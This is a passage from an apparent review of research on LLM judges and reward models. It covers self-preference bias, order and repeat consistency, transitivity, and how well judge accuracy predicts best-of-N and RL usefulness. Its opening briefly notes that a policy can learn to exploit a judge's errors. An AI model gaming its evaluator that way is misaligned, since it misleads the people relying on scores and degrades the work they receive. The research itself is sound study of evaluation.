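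Motwani and colleagues also prove that a small, idealised training step on pairwise verdicts raises average quality whenever the gain from choosing between two samples is positive. But if the model learns to write responses that exploit the judge's errors, the gain becomes negative, and further training makes the responses worse.

### Comparing its own answers with other models'

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the evidence of self-preference came from open-ended questions, where a model that chooses its own response may have written the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* addressed this with tasks that have checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and short programming tasks. Eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models,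 ranging from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o. The judges saw no author names, gave a verdict without reasoning, and could declare a tie.

The researchers measured judging accuracy only on mixed pairs. Across the 11 judges, its correlation with accuracy on the task itself was 0.795 for mathematics, 0.708 for MMLU and 0.899 for programming.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because one answer in every pair is the judge's own. A judge that always chooses its own answer is right on every mixed pair where it solved the problem. If it solves far more problems than the other model, it will score close to 100% without assessing anything. Qwen2.5-72B came close to this against Mistral-7B on MATH500. It judged 98.8% of the mixed pairs correctly, but it chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong.

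The same problem affects the finding that strong models are usually right when they favour their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B chose their own answer in a mixed mathematics pair, it was correct more than 95% of the time. On MMLU and programming, the figure was between 81% and 89%. These are averages over seven rivals, most of them much weaker. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B was right to choose its own answer 87% of the time in mathematics, 45% on MMLU and 40% in programming. A strong model's preference for its own answer is therefore a fair guide only when the rival model is weaker.

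### Favouritism or the same mistake twice

When Qwen2.5-72B judged MATH500 questions that it had answered incorrectly and the other model had answered correctly, it preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models generally preferred their own wrong answers at a higher rate than weaker ones in such cases, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

The 86% is an unweighted average across seven rivals. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Some of the 100% figures rest on very few questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's judging accuracy against Mistral-7B was 98.8%, so it can have wrongly preferred its own answer on at most six of 500 problems. The published tables also contradict each other. In one, Qwen always preferred its own wrong answer when Phi-3.5 was right, but in another it never did. The 86% is therefore a rough figure. Qwen's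 rates against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small are probably a better guide to how it judges its own mistakes when the rival is strong.

Even an exact figure wouldn't show that models favour their own responses, because a judge that repeats a mistake it made when answering will prefer the wrong response, whoever wrote it. The judges in this experiment gave their verdicts immediately, so they had little chance to notice a mistake.

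The ideal control would have the judge compare the correct response with another model's response that reaches the same wrong answer the judge gave. If the judge still chose the wrong answer in 86% of cases, the original result would reflect a repeated mistake. If the rate fell to 60%, the other 26 points would come from something about the judge's own text, such as its wording or line of argument.

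*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control. The researchers took cases in which a judge's own response was wrong or inferior, replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior response to the same question, and measured how much the judge's probability of choosing the response changed. They applied this to four earlier sets of experiments, including the one on checkable tasks, with 16 models and nine datasets.

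On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained when another model's bad response replaced the judge's own, so that share couldn't have been a preference for the judge's own work. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no preference for its own bad response over the other model's, or slightly favoured the other model's. On a reading-comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of beating the right answer, and gave other models' wrong answers a 36.5% chance.

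The average hides a trend, however. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval:

| Judge's size | Probability of choosing its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

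The smallest models were close to guessing, and whose response they saw made no difference. The larger models chose bad responses much less often, but who wrote the response mattered more. For the 32B model, the excess is about half the original figure, so uncertainty explains far less of its self-preference than the 89.6% average suggests.

This excess isn't necessarily favouritism either. Roytburg and colleagues matched responses by whether they lost to the same rival response, not by how badly they lost. A 32B model's losing response may have lost narrowly, and may be better than the one that replaced it. On questions with a single answer, the replacement may also contain a different mistake. A judge that repeats its original mistake would then favour its own response because the answers agree, even if it gave no weight to who wrote it.

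### Separating quality from self-preference

To tell whether a judge favoured a worse open-ended response, we need a separate verdict on which response is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the combined verdicts of three other models. On 100 pairs of responses, these agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Chance would have produced about 54% agreement, given how often the models and the annotators each chose the stronger model. On roughly a quarter of the pairs, a judge that agreed with people could appear to favour itself wrongly, or a judge that wrongly favoured itself could appear correct. The AlpacaEval results above depend on the same data.

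In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of responses of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses by 20 models, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own response from these pairs, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that contained none of its responses. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Having the judge compare responses on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

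The method's weak point is that it matches responses by their average score. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same response were within 0.25 of each other only 48% of the time, so two responses with nearly equal averages could still differ noticeably in quality. If a judge tends to favor its own responses for strengths that those scores don't reflect, the method would count that as bias.

Another approach, which needs no quality scores, is to have different judges compare the same responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether judges favour models from their own family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared responses to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own output.

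Across the four families, judges gave their own family's responses an average of 6.7 points more support than the other three judges did. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the other judges, which is the same 7.6-point difference. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families is misleading because it ignores how the other judges rated each family. By that measure, the Qwen judge appears strongly biased (62% against an average of 46%) and the Yi judge appears unbiased (49.7% against 50.1%).

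Much of this preference seems to be for familiar text. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote a response gave each token about twice the probability, on average, that judges from other families did. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each response was to the judge, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. Familiarity could therefore explain much of the preference without a judge recognising its own work, though this doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause, because models from the same family have other things in common.

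Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, made a similar comparison for 12 models that write captions for images. They adjusted for how generous each judge was, then compared the judges' scores for each model's captions. All 12 models rated their own captions more highly than the average judge did. InternVL2.5-8B had the largest gap, rating its own captions 3.02 standard deviations above that average. This makes it a clear outlier among the judges, but doesn't show that the bias was large in practice, because a small difference in ratings can produce a large standardised score.

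### Telling the judge who wrote the response

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed each model's writing style from the test. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose, from a list of 200 story elements, 20 that they thought would make a good story. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten rated every set of 20 from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

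When the judges weren't told which model made each selection, seven of the ten rated their own higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero. Individual judges still varied a good deal, so some may favour their own selections while others underrate them.

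The researchers then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, and it made no difference who had actually made it. All ten judges showed this pattern. Compared with its unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for work labelled as its own and barely changed them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

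The effect also appeared when the judges rated research proposals, where the "own" label raised ratings for novelty and overall quality but lowered them for feasibility. A model may have learned from its training text that authors should sound modest about some qualities and confident about others.

These results don't explain Qwen2.5-72B's 86%, since the judges in that experiment saw no labels. They matter more for systems that ask a model to review "your previous answer", where removing the label is an easy precaution. The near-zero result for unlabelled selections also doesn't rule out the familiarity effect that Awuni and colleagues found. The models hadn't written any of the text in those selections, so a judge had no familiar wording to prefer.

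### What changes when the judge reasons first

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* also tested five judges with and without reasoning before the verdict. Qwen2.5-72B wasn't among them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge preferred its own wrong answer to a right one:

| Judge | Maths, no reasoning | Maths, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning | Code, no reasoning | Code, reasoning |
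|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 48.1 | 41.2 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 63.6 | 40.4 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 68.4 | 63.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 76.0 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 30.1 |

Reasoning lowered the rate in all 15 comparisons, though by very different amounts. It generally helped less on MMLU, where many questions depend on whether the model has learned a particular fact.

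Versions of the same five models trained for long reasoning on the output of DeepSeek-R1 did better still, preferring their own wrong answers in only 5–16% of cases in programming and 15–35% in mathematics. But each of these models judged its own new answers, so it had different mistakes to recognise. The comparison between short reasoning and none is better controlled because the model and its answers stayed the same.

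A judge that works through a problem again may catch its earlier mistake, so these results fit the idea that much apparent self-preference is a repeated mistake. They don't show that reasoning makes a judge less partial to its own work. Evidence for that would be reasoning reducing a judge's preference for its own wrong answers more than its preference for other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues made this comparison and found only limited evidence of such a difference.

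## Consistency tests that need no human labels

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires reference labels, which are expensive to collect and sometimes wrong. Some mistakes can be detected without labels, because two verdicts that contradict each other can't both be right. Researchers look for contradictions by repeating a comparison, swapping the order of the two responses, checking whether verdicts on three responses form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and comparing head-to-head verdicts with scores the judge gives each response separately. None of these tests compares the judge's verdicts with the answers the same model writes.

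### Repeating a comparison

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Suppose a judge picks response A with probability *p* and response B otherwise. Two independent verdicts contradict each other when one is A and the other is B, so

contradiction rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

A judge that picks A 90% of the time contradicts itself in 18% of repeats, and one that guesses does so in 50%.

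Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The contradiction rate, which is the chance that two verdicts on the same pair differ, is higher because either verdict can be the unusual one. If 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair go to the less favoured response, the contradiction rate for that pair is 23.5%.

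Consistency also varied widely between pairs. Each judge departed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 of the 29 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, which makes contradictions more likely. The order of the responses also varied at random, so position bias may have caused some of the changes.

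Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, kept the order fixed and sent each prompt three times. GPT-4o-mini changed under 3% of its verdicts between runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 4%. Two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, changed 11–15%. The overall rate doesn't show whether a judge is slightly inconsistent on every pair or very inconsistent on some. A rate of 12% could come from a judge that gives its usual verdict 94% of the time on every pair, or from one that never changes its verdict on about three-quarters of the pairs and picks at random on the rest.

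Taking the majority of repeated verdicts can reduce this kind of noise. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, on average. But a more consistent judge doesn't necessarily agree better with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated the same score 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well.

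An exact repeat is also the easiest version of the test to pass. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on both exact repeats and reworded requests, and found that rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks.

### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, researchers show a judge the same two responses in both orders. Even a judge with no position bias, which picks response A with the same probability *p* in either order, will contradict itself in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases.

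Now suppose the judge picks A with probability p₁ when A comes first and p₂ when A comes second. The contradiction rate after a swap is

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

Subtracting the average contradiction rate for repeats in a fixed order from the rate for swaps leaves (p₁ − p₂)², the part due to position, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the judge picks A when A comes first and when it comes second. For example, a judge that picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second contradicts itself in 50% of swaps. It contradicts itself in 18% of repeats with A first and 50% with A second, or 34% on average, so position accounts for the other 16 percentage points (0.4²).

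Zarei and colleagues repeated the same comparisons with the responses swapped and with their order unchanged. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself about 46% of the time when the responses were swapped but only 1.6% of the time when they weren't, so nearly all its inconsistency came from their order. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself 21–26% of the time with the responses swapped and 15% with the order unchanged, so more than half of what looked like position bias was ordinary variation between runs.

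*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a benchmark based on swapping the order of two responses. The judge's verdict on responses i and j, shown in that order, is y(i,j), which is 1 if i wins, −1 if j wins and 0 for a tie. A judge is inconsistent on a pair if y(i,j) ≠ −y(j,i), so a tie in one order and a win in the other also counts as inconsistent.

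In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, Llama3-8B was inconsistent 76.2% of the time, Qwen3-4B 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 25.3%. Llama's verdicts must have depended on the order, because random variation alone can't explain its figure. With three possible verdicts, a judge that ignores order will give the same verdict in both orders at least a third of the time, so it will be inconsistent at most 67% of the time.

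The full benchmark has 650 questions with six responses each, and judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the responses. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so the task resembles best-of-N selection. These are the shares of inconsistent pairs, in per cent:

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
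| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |

In the paper's abstract, the rate on hard cases is nearly a quarter for both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, but in the detailed results it is much higher for GPT-5-Chat.

Inconsistency fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. Combining three judges into a panel also helped a little, but having copies of one model debate usually made the verdicts less consistent.

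Some newer judges do much better, at least on other sets of pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested models released up to March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict after a swap on 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs and 2.0% of JudgeBench pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 3.8% and 2.2%. Older models changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's was 12.7% and 38.0%. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not describe how the newest judges perform in normal use.

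### Moving the article

Experiments on summaries show that a judge's preference for whichever response comes first can depend on the rest of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then had four judges compare the summaries in pairs. All the summaries were about a tenth as long as the article, which removed most of the effect of length. The prompt placed the article either before or after the two summaries.

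When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both before and after the two were swapped on 52% of pairs, and the second both times on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, these figures were 7% and 26%. In both layouts, it favoured the summary next to the article. The other judges did too, except GPT-4o-mini when the article came first. GPT-OSS-120b's preference was very slight when the article came last.

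Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. They checked whether the pairs with contradictory verdicts were more alike than the others and found almost no difference, with averages of 0.876 and 0.868 on a measure of similarity in meaning. This is weak evidence either way, because nearly all the summaries were similar and because similar summaries can still differ in quality, for example when they match except for one false number.

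Allowing judges to call a pair equal, with no other change, increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges often called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. Disagreement fell when judges first wrote a separate analysis of each summary, then compared the summaries on four criteria, with ties allowed. It was 44–65% lower than when they used the same criteria without the analyses or ties. But the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of these comparisons, and called the summaries equal both times in at least half.

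### Checking three responses for a cycle

Transitivity requires a judge that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Three comparisons without ties have eight possible combinations of verdicts, two of which form a cycle, so random verdicts produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. In general, if the verdicts are independent,

P(cycle) = P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) + P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C).

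A judge can produce cycles even if its underlying preferences are perfectly transitive. If it prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry model it prefers A to C 84% of the time. If it judges each pair once, its verdicts form a cycle in 15% of such triples. The rate falls to 2% if the first two probabilities are 90%. Randomness alone can therefore be expected to produce a few cycles among closely matched responses.

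*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments generally became less transitive as the models it compared got closer in performance. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning before the verdict made pairwise judgments more accurate but less transitive.

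True cycles were rare among the summaries. Zarei and colleagues looked only at triples in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these triples formed a cycle, and in half of the settings none did. But fewer than half of all triples met this condition, and in the worst setting only 117 of 800 did.

SAGE also measures transitivity by counting, for each question, how many of the judge's 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini-2.5-Pro needed 4.1 changes per question on the hard version. But any pair with contradictory verdicts in the two orders needs at least one change, and those pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.1 (25% of 15 pairs). For GPT-5-Chat, they account for 6.5 of 6.7. The measure therefore mostly counts the same order-swap contradictions again, and adds little evidence of circular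 preferences.

Ties allow another kind of violation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count two kinds:

- A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C.
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C.

One study compared each pair of responses in both orders and recorded contradictory verdicts as ties. It then measured how many groups of four or five responses contained at least one violation of transitivity. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 7.2% for groups of four and 15.2% for groups of five. The rate is higher for groups of five because they contain ten triples, while groups of four contain only four. If every verdict were random and ties were impossible, 62.5% of groups of four and 88% of groups of five would contain a cycle.

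Most of the violations involved ties, and such violations aren't necessarily irrational. Suppose three responses deserve 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8 out of 10, and the judge can't detect differences smaller than 0.5. It will call neighbouring responses equal but correctly prefer the best to the worst.

### Scores against direct comparisons

A judge can also be inconsistent by scoring response A above response B but picking B when comparing the two directly. Wang and colleagues count a conflict whenever the head-to-head winner didn't receive the higher score, or when the judge called a tie despite giving different scores. With scores on a five-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B had conflicts on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%.

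Not all of these are real contradictions. If a judge gives two responses a 4 each but prefers one in a direct comparison, that counts as a conflict under the definition, but the scale may have been too coarse to show the difference.

The remedy, also called TrustJudge, uses the probabilities a judge assigns to its possible answers. For scores, it asks for a rating on a 100-point scale and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging can separate responses that have the same most likely score. On a five-point scale, suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

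For comparisons, the method adds up the probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge gives A 60%, B 30% and a tie 10% in one order, then A 20%, B 70% and a tie 10% in the other. The usual procedure would record a tie because the two verdicts differ. TrustJudge picks B, because its total is 1.0 and A's is 0.8. The table shows the results, in per cent:

| Judge | Score conflicts, before | Score conflicts, after | Groups of five with a violation, before | Groups of five with a violation, after |
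|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 29.2 | 54.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 23.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

The large drop in transitivity violations comes partly from removing ties, since most violations involved them. Wang and colleagues also report that verdicts matched the reference more often, rising from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. But a tie counts as wrong when the reference names a winner, so replacing ties with coin flips would also raise the figure on those pairs. An earlier method that used probabilities had already reduced Llama-3.1-70B's conflicts to 15.8%, so most of the improvement in scoring came simply from using them. The method can't be used with many commercial models because their providers don't reveal these probabilities.

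Feng and colleagues also compared each judge's scores for two responses with its direct choice between them. The two agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard pairs for GPT-5-Chat, and on 68.5% and 32.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Random scores without ties would match the direct choice about half the time, so the lower rates on hard pairs probably mean that many of those pairs received equal scores. The judges may seldom have preferred a response they had scored lower.

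### Prices that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, avoid the problem of coarse scales by having models answer in dollars. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In separate prompts, the models compared two offers and estimated how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

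A model's estimates of the most a person would pay for each of two options should agree with its estimate of how much the preferred option's price could rise before the person stopped preferring it. Suppose the model estimates that a person would pay at most $400 for a flight that costs $300 and $500 for another that costs $350. The flights are then worth $100 and $150 more than their prices, so the second could become $50 more expensive before the person stopped preferring it. If the model gives a very different figure when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

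Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared averages, so random variation between answers can't easily explain the results. The two estimates differed by more than chance would explain in 42–88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured different offers in 2–13%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, with six.

The researchers also compared direct answers with the sum of several smaller steps, such as from offer A to an intermediate offer and then to offer B. This test is stricter than ordinary transitivity because the amounts must add up as well as favour the same offer. The models often failed it, but the direct and summed estimates clearly favoured different offers in at most 4.2% of cases.

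These models were pricing goods for someone else, not judging text, so the rates don't carry over to reward modelling. But the results show that current models can give systematically different answers when the form of the question changes, and that averaging more answers to the same question doesn't remove those differences.

### How consistent people are

Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare responses to 50 of SAGE's questions. The students' verdicts in the two orders were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat was about as consistent as the students on easy pairs and less consistent on hard ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro was more consistent than the students on both.

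This comparison favours the models, because different students judged the two orders. The researchers did this so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict, but the human figures therefore include disagreements between people, whereas each model was compared only with itself. A fair comparison would need the same person to judge a pair twice, with enough time in between to forget the first verdict.

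People's choices can be intransitive too. Ford and colleagues cite a 1969 paper in which the psychologist Amos Tversky reported such choices. They also cite later work that found that violations occur mostly between options of nearly equal value and that serious violations are rare after allowing for random variation.

### The case for tolerating inconsistency

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistency is a poor reason to reject a judge. They say contradictions occur mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong verdict hardly affects the ranking the judge produces.

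Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If two texts differ in strength by Δ, then

log P(stronger wins) − log P(weaker wins) = Δ.

Reversing a verdict therefore changes how well the data fit the model by exactly Δ. When Δ is 0.1, the stronger text should win 52.5% of the time, an unbiased judge will contradict itself in about half of repeats, and switching a verdict to the weaker text worsens the fit by only 0.1. When Δ is 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, contradictions should occur in 9% of repeats, and the same switch worsens the fit by 3.

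Random mistakes on close pairs also tend to cancel when a ranking combines many comparisons, while mistakes on distant pairs are more likely to push a text's score consistently in one direction. But an overall consistency rate weights every pair equally, so it can mostly reflect close pairs that have little effect on the ranking.

Brocai and Becker first tested this in a simulation. All the simulated judges agreed with a simulated person on exactly 60% of pairs, but they differed in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges that disagreed more often on distant pairs produced less accurate rankings. These differences in accuracy shrank when all the judges agreed with the person more often.

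They then tested six small judges on two collections of 200 texts. One contained reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contained student essays with human grades. Each judge compared texts in both orders, and the Bradley-Terry model turned its verdicts into one ranking per collection, for 12 rankings in all.

Across these results, overall consistency after swapping had a rank correlation of 0.559 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.245 for consistency on the quarter of pairs that human ratings placed closest together, and 0.897 for the quarter furthest apart. The 0.897 correlation was significant even after correcting for testing several measures.

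Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of reading passages when their order was swapped, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.676, almost as high as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.691. Whenever Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict, it had chosen the passage shown first both times, so each passage won once and the verdicts cancelled out. The remaining pairs were more often far apart in quality, and its verdicts on them were enough to recover most of the order. It still ranked the passages less accurately than Gemma-3-12B, which kept its verdict 76% of the time and reached a correlation of 0.830.

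The transitivity results support the same conclusion. None of the six judges produced a strict cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Almost all violations involved two ties and a win, and their frequency correlated closely with how inconsistent judges were when the order of the responses was swapped.

### How far the argument reaches

Twelve results are too few to establish that overall consistency is a weak predictor. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.559 from 12 points is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.86. The range for 0.897 is roughly 0.67 to 0.97, so the two ranges overlap. The results also aren't independent, because each judge appears twice. The correlation with overall consistency, calculated separately for each collection from the published figures, is about 0.8 for the essays and 0.4 for the reading passages. That difference could be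 due to chance, because each collection has only six judges.

SAGE's results are more favourable to consistency tests. Across its 13 judges, inconsistency after swapping had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2 questions. Those judges ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini-2.5-Pro, so general ability may explain much of the correlation. Brocai and Becker tested six small judges, using only education tasks.

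Brocai and Becker's case for Gemma-3-4B also depends on showing every pair in both orders. With a single order, the model's strong preference for the first text wouldn't cancel out. Their better measure needs human ratings to identify which pairs are far apart, so it loses the main advantage of a consistency test.

The argument works best for ranking texts that vary widely in quality. In best-of-N selection, the candidates are often close in quality, so choosing the worse of two does little harm each time, but a judge that can't tell them apart can't produce much selection gain. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve, and when people use judges to rank leading models that perform similarly.

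Some contradictions involve more than a small difference in quality. JudgeBench pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so Llama 3.3 70B's contradictions on 25.3% of those pairs were mistakes. The model may have been unable to tell which answer was better, but the difference would matter to a user who received the wrong one.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

A judge that always preferred the longer response, and scored responses by length, would pass all four tests. It would give the same verdict every time, regardless of the order of the responses, and would never form a cycle or contradict its scores. It could still judge badly, as did the length-based rule that did worse than guessing on PPE's correctness pairs. A judge's preference for its own responses can be just as stable.

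A scalar reward model avoids most contradictions because it gives each response a single score. High consistency is therefore not evidence that it has learned the right preferences.

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still fail another consistency test. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias on MT-Bench. Yet its repeat reliability was 0.992, where 1 is perfect, because it made the same biased choice each time. Its chance-corrected agreement with JudgeBench's labels was the third lowest. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring repeat reliability and position bias together, along with accuracy on at least two benchmarks.

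Contradictions put a lower limit on a judge's error rate. If each pair has a single correct verdict, a judge that gives two incompatible verdicts on a pair must be wrong at least once, so its error rate is at least half its contradiction rate. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 43.6% of SAGE's hard pairs, so at least 21.8% of its verdicts there were wrong. A judge that never contradicts itself could still have any error rate from 0 to 100%.

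## Whether judging accuracy predicts usefulness

Running a full training experiment for every candidate judge is slow and expensive, so developers often rely on benchmark accuracy instead. Accuracy predicts a judge's usefulness well for best-of-N selection but much less well for reinforcement learning.

### Picking the best of sixteen

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each reward model then picked one response per prompt. Across the reward models, the average quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. The subject scores also helped predict performance, and the mathematics score was especially good at predicting how well a reward model picked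 correct solutions in mathematics and code.

The researchers deliberately used a weak generator. When they tried stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, more of the 16 responses were correct, so a good judge had less room to improve the results. Results on the different tests also stopped correlating. The 0.87 figure therefore applies when samples vary widely in quality, and the link is probably weaker for a strong model on easy questions.

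### Reinforcement learning with seventeen reward models

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard algorithm. The model in training is called the policy. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. These are five of the results:

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
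|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models from the Tulu series were trained on prompts that matched the policy's, and they scored between about 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2. The policy scored between 59.5 and 60.7 with all nine, so a higher RewardBench 2 score made no visible difference once the reward model was decent.

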